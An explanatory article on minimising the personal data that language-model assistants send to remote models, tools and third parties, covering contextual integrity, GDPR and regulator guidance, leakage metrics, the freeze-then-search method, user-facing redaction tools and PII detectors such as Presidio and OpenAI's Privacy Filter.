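# Minimising user data before a language-model assistant sends it to tools or third parties

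## What assistants send out, and what minimising it means

Data minimisation means sending only the personal data that a stated task needs. Data protection law has required it for years, and it is now also used in assistants built on language models. These programs read a person's messages and files, plan a task and carry it out by contacting other systems. An assistant may pass text to a larger model on a company's servers, send requests to outside software, fill in forms on websites and exchange messages with people or other assistants. Anyone or anything that receives the data is a recipient. A minimiser is a component that decides what user data may be sent and rewrites it, using fixed rules, a model or both. It runs on the trusted side, which is the device or system that is allowed to hold the user's full data.

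The rewriting takes two main forms. Redaction deletes a private detail or replaces it with a neutral placeholder. Generalisation replaces the detail with a less specific true one, such as a city for a street address. If the recipient's answer contains placeholders, software on the trusted side can replace them with the original details, which is called restoration.

Some other protections address similar concerns in different ways. Encrypted or hardware-protected computing lets a provider process data that its staff cannot read, but the data still goes out in full. A provider's promise to delete prompts, if kept, limits how long it stores them. Work on memorisation tries to stop a model from repeating its training data, which was the main privacy question when language models only answered questions (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026, *Agents That Know Too Much*). Minimisation does not replace any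 of these protections, because details that the task needs will still leave the trusted side, and a minimiser cannot control what happens to them afterwards.

### One booking and its recipients

Suppose Elena asks the assistant on her phone to book a table for four near her office on Friday evening. The assistant can read her email and her health notes. In her email, it finds the thread where she and three friends planned the dinner, and where one of them, Tom, mentions that he has just separated from his wife. Her health notes list a peanut allergy and type 2 diabetes.

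The local model on the phone is too weak to plan the booking well, so the assistant copies the request, the thread and the notes into one prompt and sends it to a stronger remote model run by an outside provider. The provider now holds all of this information, including the news of Tom's separation. The remote model returns a tool call, a structured request with named fields, for a booking platform. The fields are restaurant, date, time, party size, name, phone number and a free-text box for special requests. Private details are most likely to leak through the free-text box, because the model can mention Elena's health and Tom's marriage there as reasons for a sugar-free dessert and a quiet table. The platform's operator stores the call and forwards the note to the restaurant, where staff read it. If the restaurant replies with a question, the assistant looks for the answer in the same records.

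| Recipient | What it needs | What it could see without a minimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Remote model's provider | Date, time, party size, area, the allergy | The whole email thread, both health conditions, every name and number in them |
| Booking platform | Restaurant, date, time, party size, a name, a phone number, the allergy | The same, plus anything the model wrote in the free-text box |
| Restaurant | Date, time, party size, a name, a phone number, the allergy | The platform's note, plus the assistant's answers to any questions |

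The necessary data differs from row to row. The restaurant needs Elena's name and number, but the remote model can plan with placeholders, and the phone can restore the real values in the tool call before sending it on. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, breaks down an email agent's work in the same way in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). The agent needs the addressee's name to send a reply but not to check its syntax, and it has no reason to analyse the content when sending it.

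### Where a minimiser can sit

A chatbot's developer could enforce privacy at one point by filtering the final answer. Lahjouji and Colaco argue that agents have no such single point, because sensitive data also travels in the queries an agent writes, the results it retrieves, the arguments it passes to tools, its messages to other agents and its memory. Designers have responded by placing minimisers at three different points along the data's path.

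One place for a minimiser is just before a remote model. In *Protecting Users From Themselves* (Ngong, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025), a small model on the user's own machine identifies the subject and task of a prompt, sorts its sensitive details into essential and non-essential, and proposes a new wording, which the user can accept, edit or refuse. *Need to Know* (Huang, Cao and Yang, 2026) studies a related arrangement in which the local model rewrites the request, sends only the rewrite, and then combines the remote model's answer with the original request. For Elena, a minimiser here would remove the mention of Tom's separation before the provider saw it, but it would not affect a later step in which the assistant fills in the booking form directly from her records.

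A minimiser can also filter the user's records before the agent sees them. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) splits the work between two language models. The first reads the task and selects the records appropriate to it. The second, the agent, receives only those records and talks to the outside party. The agent cannot reveal records it never received, whatever the outside party writes to it. The drawback is that the minimiser has to choose before the conversation starts, so if the outside party turns out to have a good reason for wanting something else, the agent must go back to the user.

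The last point at which data can be minimised is the tool call itself. The recipient and the fields are already fixed, so the decision about what to send is at its most concrete. The AEPD treats tool calls as partial outputs that may escape the user's notice. It recommends checks on their parameters, rigid formats, and filters on data in transit to third parties, and suggests that small language models could do the filtering. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of disclosure through tool calls, focuses on the difference between having access to data and transferring it. For example, an assistant may properly use a postal address to arrange a delivery but should not include it in a product-support request. Minimising data at the tool call is too late to keep it from the remote model that wrote the call. A text filter also misses what an agent discloses through its actions on a page.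 In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) describe tests on Amazon and eBay with OpenAI's gpt-4o, o3 and o4-mini, in which agents disclosed irrelevant facts about the user through clicks, scrolling and navigation five times as often as through typed text.

Elena's assistant, which uses private records, a remote model and a tool, has a use for all three.

### What a recipient might do

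How strict a minimiser must be depends on what the recipient might do with the data. The mildest case is what Roh and colleagues call a passive observer, which only stores and analyses what it receives, as an ordinary shopping site can do with its server logs. The observer records what the agent types and clicks. It cannot see the user's original request or the agent's reasoning, and it does not alter the page, but it can still draw inferences from what it records. In one of their examples, a user wants glucose test strips, and her emails happen to mention a divorce. An agent that searches for strips "for recently divorced women" discloses the divorce directly. A search for "blood glucose for single mom" reveals it almost as clearly, and a filter for the word "divorced" would miss it.

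A more active recipient asks for more than it needs, though not necessarily as a trick. Many forms ask for a date of birth for no clear reason. Bagdasarian and colleagues imagine a restaurant that asks about the customer's relationship status during a booking. They call this party context-preserving, and distinguish it from one that invents a false situation to persuade the agent to disclose data, which is much harder to defend against.

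A recipient can also combine data from many requests. Suppose the booking platform also handles taxis and pharmacy deliveries. A sugar-free dessert, a ride to a clinic and an order of test strips each look harmless, but together they nearly reveal a diagnosis. *Beyond Jailbreaking* (2025), which tested assistants with an automated questioner over several turns of conversation, found that leaks often build up through such fragments. The questioner succeeded in up to 75% of cases where the assistant had to withhold a fact only in certain contexts. It also inferred a good deal about the hidden fact in conversations where the assistant never stated it. A minimiser that judges each message on its own can't prevent this, because each message passes. Lahjouji and Colaco rank inference across sessions and leaks by combination as the two least protected risks for agents. Of the controls they survey,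 only information-flow control covers both. It labels each piece of data and keeps the label attached as the data moves and merges.

### Contextual integrity and the legal rule

Most research on minimisers takes its notion of what a recipient ought to get from contextual integrity, a theory that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. The theory defines privacy as the flow of information in ways that fit the norms of its context, rather than as secrecy or control over one's data. Five parameters describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information passes). A transmission principle might be confidentiality, where the recipient may not pass the information on, or reciprocity, where the recipient shares the same kind of information in return.

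When Elena's assistant tells the restaurant about her allergy, she is the subject, the assistant is the sender acting on her behalf, the restaurant is the recipient, the type is health information, and the principle is that the kitchen uses it to keep her safe. Telling her employer the same fact would be intrusive. If the assistant instead told the restaurant about Tom's separation, nearly everyone would object, although the sender and the recipient would be the same. Published versions of the scheme differ slightly. Ngong and colleagues, for instance, replace the type of information, which most accounts use, with "context", meaning the domain and the user's intent.

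The theory does not specify where the norms come from. Both Ngong and colleagues and Bagdasarian and colleagues call defining them an open problem and instead use a plain instruction such as "share what the task needs". Huang and colleagues turn this into a strict test, in which a detail should go to the remote model if and only if the model needs it to help with the task. For example, a peanut allergy belongs in a request for hiking snacks but not in a request for a Python script that renames files. A filter that deletes all health information would wrongly remove the allergy from the snack request, while one that looks only for names and numbers would wrongly leave it in the script request.

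The substitution makes the idea testable but narrower. Tom's separation might help explain why the party wants a quiet corner, but Tom would still not expect a restaurant to be told about it. *The Claws in Plain Sight* requires a disclosure to be both necessary for the task and appropriate for the recipient, which seems closer to Nissenbaum's meaning. This standard is harder to apply because people differ about what is appropriate. *Say Something Else* (2026) cites earlier findings that people often disagree on what counts as a privacy violation, depending on their experience and preferences, and concludes that fixed filtering rules cannot be enough for an agent.

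Article 5(1)(c) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), the GDPR, requires that personal data be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. "Adequate" means that sending too little can also be a failing. The rule depends heavily on the purpose, which Article 5(1)(b) requires to be specified, explicit and legitimate. Article 5(2) makes the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, responsible for showing that it complies. Someone can check a tool call against a purpose such as "book a table for four", but "help the user" is so broad that almost any record could pass as necessary.

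Regulators began to apply the rule to AI agents in January 2026, when Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report on them. The report's chapter *Data protection and privacy risks* says organisations should not give an agent access to information merely because it might be useful later. It recommends choosing carefully which tools and databases an agent can reach, and mentions masking and requests for permission as further controls. It also says that the people the ICO consulted disagreed about access. Some wanted users to choose at the outset what an agent may see, while others preferred wider access because context improves an agent's results. The ICO's summary lists overly broad purposes among the new risks. None of this is binding yet. *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection*, a legal commentary from Inside Privacy, notes the report's own statement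 that it is not guidance.

The AEPD's February 2026 guide is more practical. It applies the "need to know" principle to agents, with the example of an organisation that wants to find out whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. The agent could download the whole list, including every other guest's details, or ask the organiser about that one person. The guide is written for organisations and doesn't cover domestic use, so it is more relevant to a company that deploys an assistant than to Elena with her phone.

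### Leakage, utility and two kinds of error

A minimiser can make two kinds of error. Over-disclosure is sending a private detail that the task does not need, and over-removal is removing a task-essential detail, meaning one the task requires. Leakage is the share of private details that reach the recipient unnecessarily, or the share of requests that contain at least one such detail. Utility is how well the assistant does the task after minimisation, usually compared with how well it does when it sends everything.

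Ten bookings like Elena's would contain 30 details that the restaurant needs (three per booking) and 40 private ones that it does not (four per booking). If the minimiser lets through three of the private details, two in one booking and one in another, leakage is 3 out of 40 (7.5%) counted by detail, or 2 out of 10 (20%) counted by request. If it also deletes three of the essential details, such as two phone numbers and an allergy, it retains 90% of them. If nine of the ten bookings would have been correct with everything sent, but only seven are correct after minimisation, utility drops from 90% to 70%.

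A developer could truthfully advertise that this minimiser stops 92.5% of leaks, even though one customer in five had something exposed. If the three leaks had been in three separate bookings, the rate by request would have been 30% and the rate by detail would have stayed the same. Huang and colleagues report both rates, along with the share of essential details retained and the quality of the final answer. The last two measures are needed because a minimiser could avoid all leaks by sending an empty message. Neither leak rate accounts for how harmful a leak is, so a diabetes diagnosis and a preference for quiet tables each count as one detail.

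### How much people overshare

A minimiser is worth using only if people, or the assistants acting for them, send a good deal that they need not. The most useful count comes from Ngong and colleagues, who started with more than 90,000 conversations in ShareGPT, a collection of exchanges between users and ChatGPT. They kept 11,305 single-turn conversations of 25 to 2,500 words, then used a large model, Llama-3.1-405B, to flag those containing sensitive details that the user's purpose did not require. This produced about 8,000 possible cases, which the researchers narrowed to those in which the model could identify a main context and sort the details into essential and non-essential. That left 2,849, or 25.2% of the 11,305. One user asked what a monthly medical check-up would cost and named a man whose son had just been diagnosed with type 1 diabetes. Another asked for the likely outcomes of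 a run and gave the time, the place and the names of two companions.

Other counts differ widely, mostly because they measure different things. *Automated Privacy Information Annotation in Large Language Model Interactions* (2025) reports privacy leaks in nearly a third of ShareGPT dialogues. *Trust No Bot* detected personal identifiers in over 70% of queries in WildChat, another collection of real chats, and other sensitive topics, such as drug use, in almost 15%. A task can require an identifier, so the 70% figure doesn't measure oversharing. Huang and colleagues looked for irrelevant private details in WildChat, and a GPT-4o-mini scorer picked out 656 of about 50,000 queries, a little over 1%. They were gathering test cases rather than estimating how common the problem is, and may well have applied strict criteria. Even so, the gap between 1% and 25% suggests that the rate depends heavily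 on who judges and how strictly.

People clearly overshare. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) reports that ShareGPT's public release was withdrawn because it contained social security numbers and other identifying data. Ngong and colleagues interviewed six people at their own institution who knew language models well, a tiny sample, and found that even they overlooked what their prompts disclosed indirectly. It is less clear which details were unnecessary. One of the violations in the ShareGPT count is a request for a Valentine's poem for the writer's wife, Sandy, which mentions their 13-week-old daughter, Hailey. The judge model counted personal details in the request as unnecessary, though the man who wrote it might have disagreed.

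## Deciding which details a task needs

For each private detail in a request, a minimiser must decide whether the recipient can do the task without it. Developers have tried four ways to do this. The software can follow a fixed list of data types that must not be sent, such as health information. It can use a model to read the request and judge which details matter. It can try removing details and check whether the answer is still good. Or it can highlight the details and let the user choose.

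The peanut allergy mentioned earlier shows how the four differ. An assistant needs this detail to handle a request for hiking snacks but not one for a file-renaming script.

| Way of deciding | Snack request | Code request |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list that includes health information | Removes the allergy and spoils the answer | Removes the allergy |
| A model's judgement | Keeps it, if the model sees the connection | Removes it, if the model sees that there is none |
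| Search | Keeps it, because the answer without it includes peanuts | Removes it, because the script is the same without it |
| User's choice | Keeps it, if she thinks of it | Removes it, if she notices it |

Only the fixed list has to treat both requests alike, because the allergy is the same type of data in each.

### What types and judgements can settle

Lists do work well for some types of data. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) describes a search for details that OpenAI's GPT-5 could do without in real chats from ShareGPT. The search redacted 161 of 172 names and all 24 web and email addresses, so a rule that always redacts these would rarely do harm. Of 327 places, it redacted 225, generalised 59 and kept 43 unchanged. Of 49 health details, it redacted 43, generalised three and kept three.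 No single rule for places or for health would have fitted all of these prompts.

A model can tell the two allergy requests apart because it reads the task along with the detail. The local model that Ngong and colleagues used to sort details into essential and non-essential works this way. But whether a detail is necessary also depends on which model will answer, since a strong model may infer from the rest of the prompt something that a weaker one needs to be told. When the recipient is a tool, its list of required fields gives part of the answer, but a free-text prompt has no such list. Zhou and colleagues note that it was unclear how well a model's judgements of necessity match what the answering model needs. Their search measures that need directly, so it can also be used to check the judgements.

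### Minimisation as a constrained problem

Zhou and colleagues define the goal as an optimisation problem with a constraint. Among all the versions of a prompt that still lead to a good enough answer, the minimiser should find the one that discloses least:

maximise Priv(τ(x; a)), subject to Util(R(F(τ(x; a)))) ≥ γ

Here x is the user's message and a is a list of actions, one for each private detail in it. The function τ applies the actions to produce the rewritten message. F is the model that answers, R restores the original details in its answer, and γ is the lowest acceptable utility. Priv and Util stand for any measures of privacy and utility. Each action retains, generalises or redacts a detail, in increasing order of protection, so a message with n details has 3ⁿ possible versions. The ShareGPT prompts in the study contain about seven details each, and seven details allow 2,187 versions.

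Utility comes first in this definition. A detail stays in the prompt if removing it pushes the answer below the threshold γ, however sensitive the detail and however small the loss. Other methods balance privacy against utility, or fix a level of privacy and maximise utility within it. Someone who would accept a vaguer answer to keep a diagnosis private needs a lower γ or a different rule.

The experiments use a pass-or-fail threshold. For open-ended requests, a judge model, GPT-4o, receives the user's message, the answer to the full prompt and the restored answer to the rewritten prompt. It passes the restored answer if it covers every key point in the message. For multiple-choice questions, the answering model must pick the correct option in all five runs.

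Privacy is harder to express as a number, so the researchers compared messages instead of scoring them. Their privacy comparator is a small model that takes two versions of the same message and returns the more private one, or "same" if it finds no difference. They trained it on 4,840 pairs labelled by OpenAI's o3 and tested it on 150 pairs, each labelled by at least five people. It takes 0.31 seconds per decision, while o3 takes 6.37. The speed matters because ranking T candidate versions takes on the order of T log T comparisons.

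### The search, worked by hand

Zhou and colleagues' method, freeze-then-search, has two stages. In the freeze stage, the program tests each detail by redacting it, then generalising it, while leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. If the answer fails both times, the program freezes the detail, keeping it in every later version.

The search stage starts from the most protective version that the freeze stage allows. If that version fails, the program produces new ones, each relaxing one action by one step, from redact to generalise or from generalise to retain. It puts them in a priority queue ranked by the comparator, so it always tests the most private version in the queue next. It stops at the first version that passes, and if none passes, it returns the full prompt.

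The prompt "My 3-year-old is allergic to peanuts. What snacks can I send with her to Little Acorns Nursery?" contains three private details: the child's age, her allergy and the nursery's name. Suppose the answer to the full prompt leaves out peanuts and warns against whole grapes and popcorn, which small children can choke on. The checks might then go as follows.

| Stage | Age | Allergy | Nursery | Outcome |
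|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Redacted | Kept | Kept | Pass |
| Freeze | "A young child" | Kept | Kept | Pass |
| Freeze | Kept | Redacted | Kept | Fail: suggests peanut butter |
| Freeze | Kept | "A food allergy" | Kept | Fail: does not rule out peanuts |
| Freeze | Kept | Kept | Redacted | Pass |
| Freeze | Kept | Kept | "A nursery" | Pass |
| Search | Redacted | Kept | Redacted | Fail: suggests whole grapes |
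| Search | Redacted | Kept | "A nursery" | Pass: the search stops |

The freeze stage keeps the allergy. The age and the nursery can each be removed alone, because the answering model can infer from either one that the child is small. When the search stage redacts both, the model can no longer infer this, and the answer includes grapes again. A minimiser that judged each detail separately would wrongly remove both.

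The program then queues two new versions, one with "a young child" and no nursery, and the other with "a nursery" and no age. In the table, the comparator ranked the version without the age as more private, so the program tested it first and accepted it. If the comparator had ranked them the other way round, the parent would have disclosed that the child is young and hidden the nursery. The process took eight checks, although 27 versions were possible.

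Real prompts take longer, as Zhou and colleagues show in their conference slides with a request for a holiday itinerary. The request contains six details: San Francisco, Yosemite National Park, California, Houston and two dates in January. The version that passes is 67th in the queue. It keeps Yosemite, generalises San Francisco and Houston, and redacts the rest. The answering model can probably guess San Francisco from Yosemite, which may be why the answer passes, but then the provider can too. In the paper's tests, other models seldom recovered hidden details, though they recovered generalised ones more often than redacted ones.

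### How much the search could remove

Zhou and colleagues ran the search with nine answering models on 533 prompts. Of these, 176 came from ShareGPT and 139 from WildChat. The other 218 were multiple-choice questions, 108 medical from MedQA and 110 legal from CaseHOLD. The researchers chose chats with at least three kinds of personal information, so these prompts hold more private detail than ordinary ones. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since replaced the strongest. The table gives the share of details for which the search chose each action, for five of the nine models.

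| Answering model | Redacted, open-ended | Generalised, open-ended | Kept, open-ended | Redacted, multiple-choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% | 97.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.6% | 9.9% | 7.6% | 98.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 11.2% | 14.0% | 97.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.9% | 12.0% | 18.1% | 91.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% | 32.1% |

For GPT-5, the search could redact 1,722 of the 2,009 private details in the open-ended prompts without the judge finding a difference. The other 287 are spread over 315 prompts, an average of nearly one per prompt. A minimiser that redacted every private detail would therefore match the search's result on 86% of them but still damage a large share of the requests.

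The researchers conclude that more capable models can work with less. If so, this helps, because strong models mostly run on an outside provider's servers, where minimisation matters most. There are exceptions, though. Exaone-Deep, with 32 billion parameters, allowed less redaction (60.4%) than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and Claude Sonnet 4 allowed slightly less than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The very low figure for Qwen2.5-0.5B may also have another cause. A model that small can mishandle a placeholder or give a different answer each time, and the search would count either failure as a sign that the missing detail was needed.

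### Asking a model to predict the minimum

A practical minimiser has to decide without testing dozens of versions. Zhou and colleagues therefore gave the same models the prompt, the list of private details and the available replacements, and asked for one action per detail. They told the models to prefer the stronger action whenever it left quality unchanged. They used eight models, excluding Qwen2.5-0.5B because it could not produce usable output. On the ShareGPT prompts, the models' predictions differed greatly from what the search had found for them.

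| Model | Redacted by search | Redacted by prediction | Generalised by prediction | Kept by prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.9% | 13.8% | 55.7% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.2% | 0.3% | 96.1% | 3.7% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 75.0% | 51.7% | 47.5% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.3% | 1.2% | 54.2% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.9% | 1.3% | 98.7% | 0.0% |

Results for GPT-5 were similar on WildChat, where search redacted 89.7% of details and prediction redacted 12.5%. When the researchers compared whole prompts with the search results for GPT-5, the predicted version most often disclosed more than the search had found necessary (oversharing). When models could have removed a detail, they usually replaced it with something vaguer. GPT-5 came closer to the search result on the legal questions, where it redacted 86.6% of details and the search redacted 98.8%.

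Zhou and colleagues suggest that models may be unable to identify the information they need. But GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest and weakest of the three OpenAI models, redacted about half of the details, while GPT-4.1 redacted almost none. An inability to identify needed information would not obviously explain why the weaker model redacted more. A simpler explanation that also fits the results is that models generalise details by default, perhaps because this is the safer option when they have to protect quality and cannot test the result. If so, different instructions or some training could change the default fairly easily. However, a high redaction rate does not prove that a model redacted the right details.

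The test was also hard because the instructions did not say which model would answer, so a predictor could not adjust for a strong or weak one. Zhou and colleagues propose that providers release a predictor with each model, which would run on the user's device and predict which details that model needs. Until something like this exists, a general model used as a minimiser is likely to send vaguer versions of unnecessary details instead of removing them.

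### Why the search is only a benchmark

An assistant cannot use the search as its filter, because the search sends the answering model the full prompt. The program needs the answer to that prompt to check whether a rewritten version still works. The freeze stage then sends versions in which all details but one are intact. A remote model would therefore receive all the user's data before the search showed that most of it was unnecessary. Running the search on a local model would avoid this, but the results for Qwen2.5-0.5B show that the details a small model needs poorly predict which details a large model needs. Researchers can still use the search as a benchmark, by running it once on prompts that are safe to disclose and then measuring how close a practical minimiser comes to its results.

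The multiple-choice results need more caution than the open-ended ones. Zhou and colleagues kept only questions that all nine models had answered correctly five times out of five with the full text, so that any later error must come from the missing details and not from the difficulty of the question. But this filter left only questions that even Qwen2.5-0.5B could get right. In the MedQA questions, the search redacted 709 of 743 health details and every patient's age and sex, and GPT-5 still chose the correct option each time. A doctor could hardly diagnose a patient from what was left, so the model may have relied on the wording of the options, or remembered the published questions from its training, a possibility that the researchers say future work must take into account. The figure of 97.1% therefore doesn't show how much a real patient could leave out when asking for medical advice.

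Even on open-ended prompts, the search does not always find the minimum. Some direct predictions hid more than the search result did and still passed the quality check. Chance probably explains part of this, because the judge evaluates each version only once and the answering model's output varies from run to run. The search can therefore keep a removable detail after an unlucky failure, or end on a version that passed once but would normally fail.

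### Leaving the choice to the user

The user knows things that no search can measure, such as how much she minds a detail getting out. She can choose which details to share before anything is sent, or the assistant can ask her during the task. *Rescriber* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a browser extension for the simpler case of a ChatGPT prompt. The extension highlights private details as the user types. She can replace each one with a placeholder, accept vaguer wording or leave it unchanged, and the extension restores the original details in the reply. In the paper's example, a student in South Korea asks how to handle a party with alcohol when her friend Jennie is allergic to it. She replaces Jennie's name, changes "20 years old" to "young adults" and keeps the allergy, because the advice depends on it.

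Twelve ChatGPT users who had said they worried about privacy tried the extension on a prompt from the researchers and on one of their own. They were satisfied with the answer in 49 of 58 attempts (84%). A GPT-4o judge rated those answers about as good as answers to the original prompts, except in a data-analysis task, where a table full of placeholders led to weaker answers. Participants could not always tell in advance which details mattered. One removed some health information and expected a less thorough reply, but found the new reply very similar to the old one. Another rejected replacing "downtown Troy" with "State Park" because it changed the question.

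But users' satisfaction is a poor measure of protection. The Rescriber team tested versions that ran on GPT-4o and on Llama3-8B, a model small enough for a good laptop. On a separate set of 240 texts, GPT-4o found 88% of the private details and Llama3-8B found 63%. The twelve participants hid an average of 8.0 details with the GPT-4o version and 4.1 with the other, but their ratings of the two versions did not differ significantly on protection or any other measure. Twelve people are too few to reveal a small difference, but the more likely explanation is that users cannot easily see what the software has missed.

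*Adanonymizer* (2025), by Zhang, Yi and colleagues, chooses which details to replace so that the user doesn't have to judge each one. The user drags a point across a panel with privacy on one axis and expected answer quality on the other, but cannot select full privacy and full quality together. To set this limit, the researchers asked 221 people in China to rate how risky each of 74 types of personal information was to disclose and how much the answer would suffer without it. They used the 212 valid responses. For each privacy level, the software finds the types rated riskier than that level and sets the expected quality according to whichever of them matters most to the answer.

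The two ratings did not correlate significantly, so users can often hide a risky detail with little apparent loss. Zhang and colleagues compared the panel with a fully automatic version, a version with only a privacy control, and a method that alters words by adding random noise. The 36 participants, all students, wrote prompts about work, study and daily life for GPT-4o. They spent less time making changes with the panel, thought its answers were better and preferred it overall.

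These results rest on what people believe a model needs, which may be wrong. Survey participants thought that education and work information affected answers most and put location among the types that affected them least. But in Zhou and colleagues' search on ShareGPT, GPT-5 could do without all ten educational records and 53 of 60 occupations, while the search had to keep or generalise almost a third of the places. The two studies used different prompts and categories, so the comparison is rough. *Adanonymizer* also has the weakness of a fixed list, because it rates types of information without considering the task. A peanut allergy gets the same score in a request for snacks as in a request for code.

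### What users fail to notice

Users who review a prompt can see the names and numbers in it, but clues that let a model infer personal details are harder to spot. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 adults in the United States short synthetic comments, each of which allowed a model to infer one personal attribute, such as the writer's age, occupation or place of birth. Each participant read four comments and rated how likely a model was to infer each of eight attributes. On average, they recognised the right attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%).

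The researchers then revealed the attribute and asked participants to rewrite the comment so that a model could no longer infer it. Only 28% of the rewrites worked. ChatGPT, given the same information, succeeded in 50% of cases. Among comments in which it detected something, Rescriber succeeded in 24% with placeholders and 12% with vaguer wording, but its developers built it to find explicit details rather than clues. One commenter wrote that people respected him more for driving them around, and the model inferred that he was a taxi driver. A participant changed the wording to giving people rides, which left the clue in place, while ChatGPT removed the mention of driving.

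Participants mostly paraphrased, and paraphrasing worked least well. In a sample of 124 rewrites, it succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 63% for deleting words, 67% for generalising and 71% for making the statement ambiguous. Wang and colleagues picked the sample to include roughly as many successes as failures, so these rates are useful for comparing strategies but overstate how often each one works. Overall, participants failed in nearly three cases out of four, even though they knew exactly what they had to hide. The comments were not about the participants themselves, and people may take more care with their own secrets, but a user's approval of a rewritten prompt is still weak evidence that the prompt is safe.

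### Disagreement about what is more private

Both the search and the tools for users need some ranking of which disclosures are worse, and people disagree about that ranking. When Zhou and colleagues asked raters which of two versions of a message was more private, the consensus score was below 0.8 in over half of the cases. With five raters, this means at most three gave the same answer. The trained comparator agreed with the human labels on 71% of all pairs, and on 89% of those with a consensus of 0.8 or more. Those high-consensus pairs make up less than half of the set, so the comparator's agreement on the rest must be between 53% and 71%.

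Raters often found a difference trivial and answered "same" where models picked a winner. Models also gave too much weight to how specific a detail was, and they gave dates and times more weight relative to names than raters did. The comparator learned from o3's labels, so the search probably weights some details as o3 does.

People also differ in how much they worry. After Wang and colleagues told participants what a model could infer from the four comments, 28% were not at all concerned about any of the inferences, while 44% were at least slightly concerned about all four.

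Any single standard of privacy will therefore go against many users' wishes, however accurately a model applies it. A higher score against majority labels would not solve this, because on many pairs the majority is slim. Part of the ranking can safely be fixed for everyone, because redacting a detail protects it at least as well as generalising it, and generalising it protects it at least as well as leaving it in. Versions that hide different details are harder to compare. In the nursery prompt, one parent might rather hide the child's age and another the kind of place she attends, and both versions lead to a good answer. A minimiser could use the fixed ranking where it applies and let each user set priorities for the other comparisons. Researchers who score a minimiser against one ranking should also report how often their raters agreed on it.

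## Finding private details and choosing what to put in their place

Before a minimiser can rank or remove private details, it has to find them. It then has to choose what the recipient will see in their place. This request from Priya to her assistant contains several kinds of detail:

> Write an email to my manager, Daniel Osei. I have appointments at the Royal Marsden every Tuesday from 3 March to 14 April 2026. Tell him how many Tuesdays I will miss. My staff number is 48213 and my phone number is 020 7946 0812. Thanks, Priya Nair

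The Royal Marsden is a cancer hospital in London, so its name suggests a diagnosis that Priya never mentions. A remote model needs the dates to count the seven Tuesdays, but it can write the email without the real names, the numbers or the hospital.

### Patterns, names and implied details

Detection usually starts with patterns, which are rules that match a fixed format such as a phone number. Developers often add a checksum or require a related word nearby. Patterns run almost instantly, but they miss details in unexpected formats and flag harmless text that matches. A rule for any five digits would find Priya's staff number but also match many prices and order numbers. A rule that also requires the words "staff number" would miss the number in "I'm 48213 on the payroll".

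Named-entity recognition finds details that have no fixed format. A trained model uses the surrounding words to label the names of people, places and organisations. It could find Daniel, Priya and the Royal Marsden, but labelling the Royal Marsden as an organisation doesn't reveal its connection to cancer. A minimiser needs a language model with general knowledge to detect that connection. Such a model can also recognise when several harmless facts together identify someone.

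Presidio, an open-source toolkit originally from Microsoft, finds private details using patterns and named-entity recognition, and is the usual baseline in this research. *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder* (Grötzner and Tippe, Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies, 2026) compared it with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large Google model, on 127 prompts and recorded which kinds of sensitive detail remained in each prompt after filtering.

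| | Presidio | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit personal data removed | 52.6% | 100% |
| Explicit trade secrets removed | 28.8% | 97.6% |
| Trade secrets implied by context removed | 3.1% | 89.9% |
| Average time per prompt | 0.03 seconds | 14.24 seconds |

Presidio made no errors with explicit personal data in the 75 ordinary prompts. Its failures came from 52 prompts that the researchers had filled with identifiers or designed to be difficult. The researchers ran Presidio with its default settings. A company could add rules for its own staff numbers and project codes, but such rules would not cover the implied secrets.

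Presidio also removed text that was not private. It misclassified part of the Python code "io.BytesIO" as a web address and broke the code by replacing it. In a history question about who fled the Mongol invasions, it replaced the names of the peoples and the region, which made the question impossible to answer.

### Open detectors released in 2026

A detector's precision is the share of the text it flags that is actually private, and its recall is the share of private text that it flags. Low recall leads to over-disclosure, and low precision can lead to over-removal.

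OpenAI released a free detection model, Privacy Filter, on 22 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026). The model is small enough to run on a laptop or in a web browser, and it marks names, addresses, emails, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. It has no category for organisations or health, so it would probably leave the Royal Marsden in Priya's message.

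OpenAI reports high scores for its Privacy Filter model on PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic benchmark. The model scores lower on other text, both in the company's own tests, reported in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026), and in an outside evaluation, *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026). The company's figures count tokens (words or parts of words), while Uppala uses a stricter measure that counts a detail only if the model marks its exact start and end.

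| Text | Tested by | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k | OpenAI | 94.0% | 98.0% |
| AI4Privacy, also synthetic | Uppala | 86.2% | 84.9% |
| Customer support, English | Uppala | 46.2% | 84.1% |
| Financial documents, English | Uppala | 63.8% | 49.0% |
| Medical questions | Uppala | 32.4% | 81.8% |
| Medical and legal questions | de Bourcy and colleagues | 41.4% | 79.5% |
| The same, after training on a tenth of the data | de Bourcy and colleagues | 96.3% | 96.0% |

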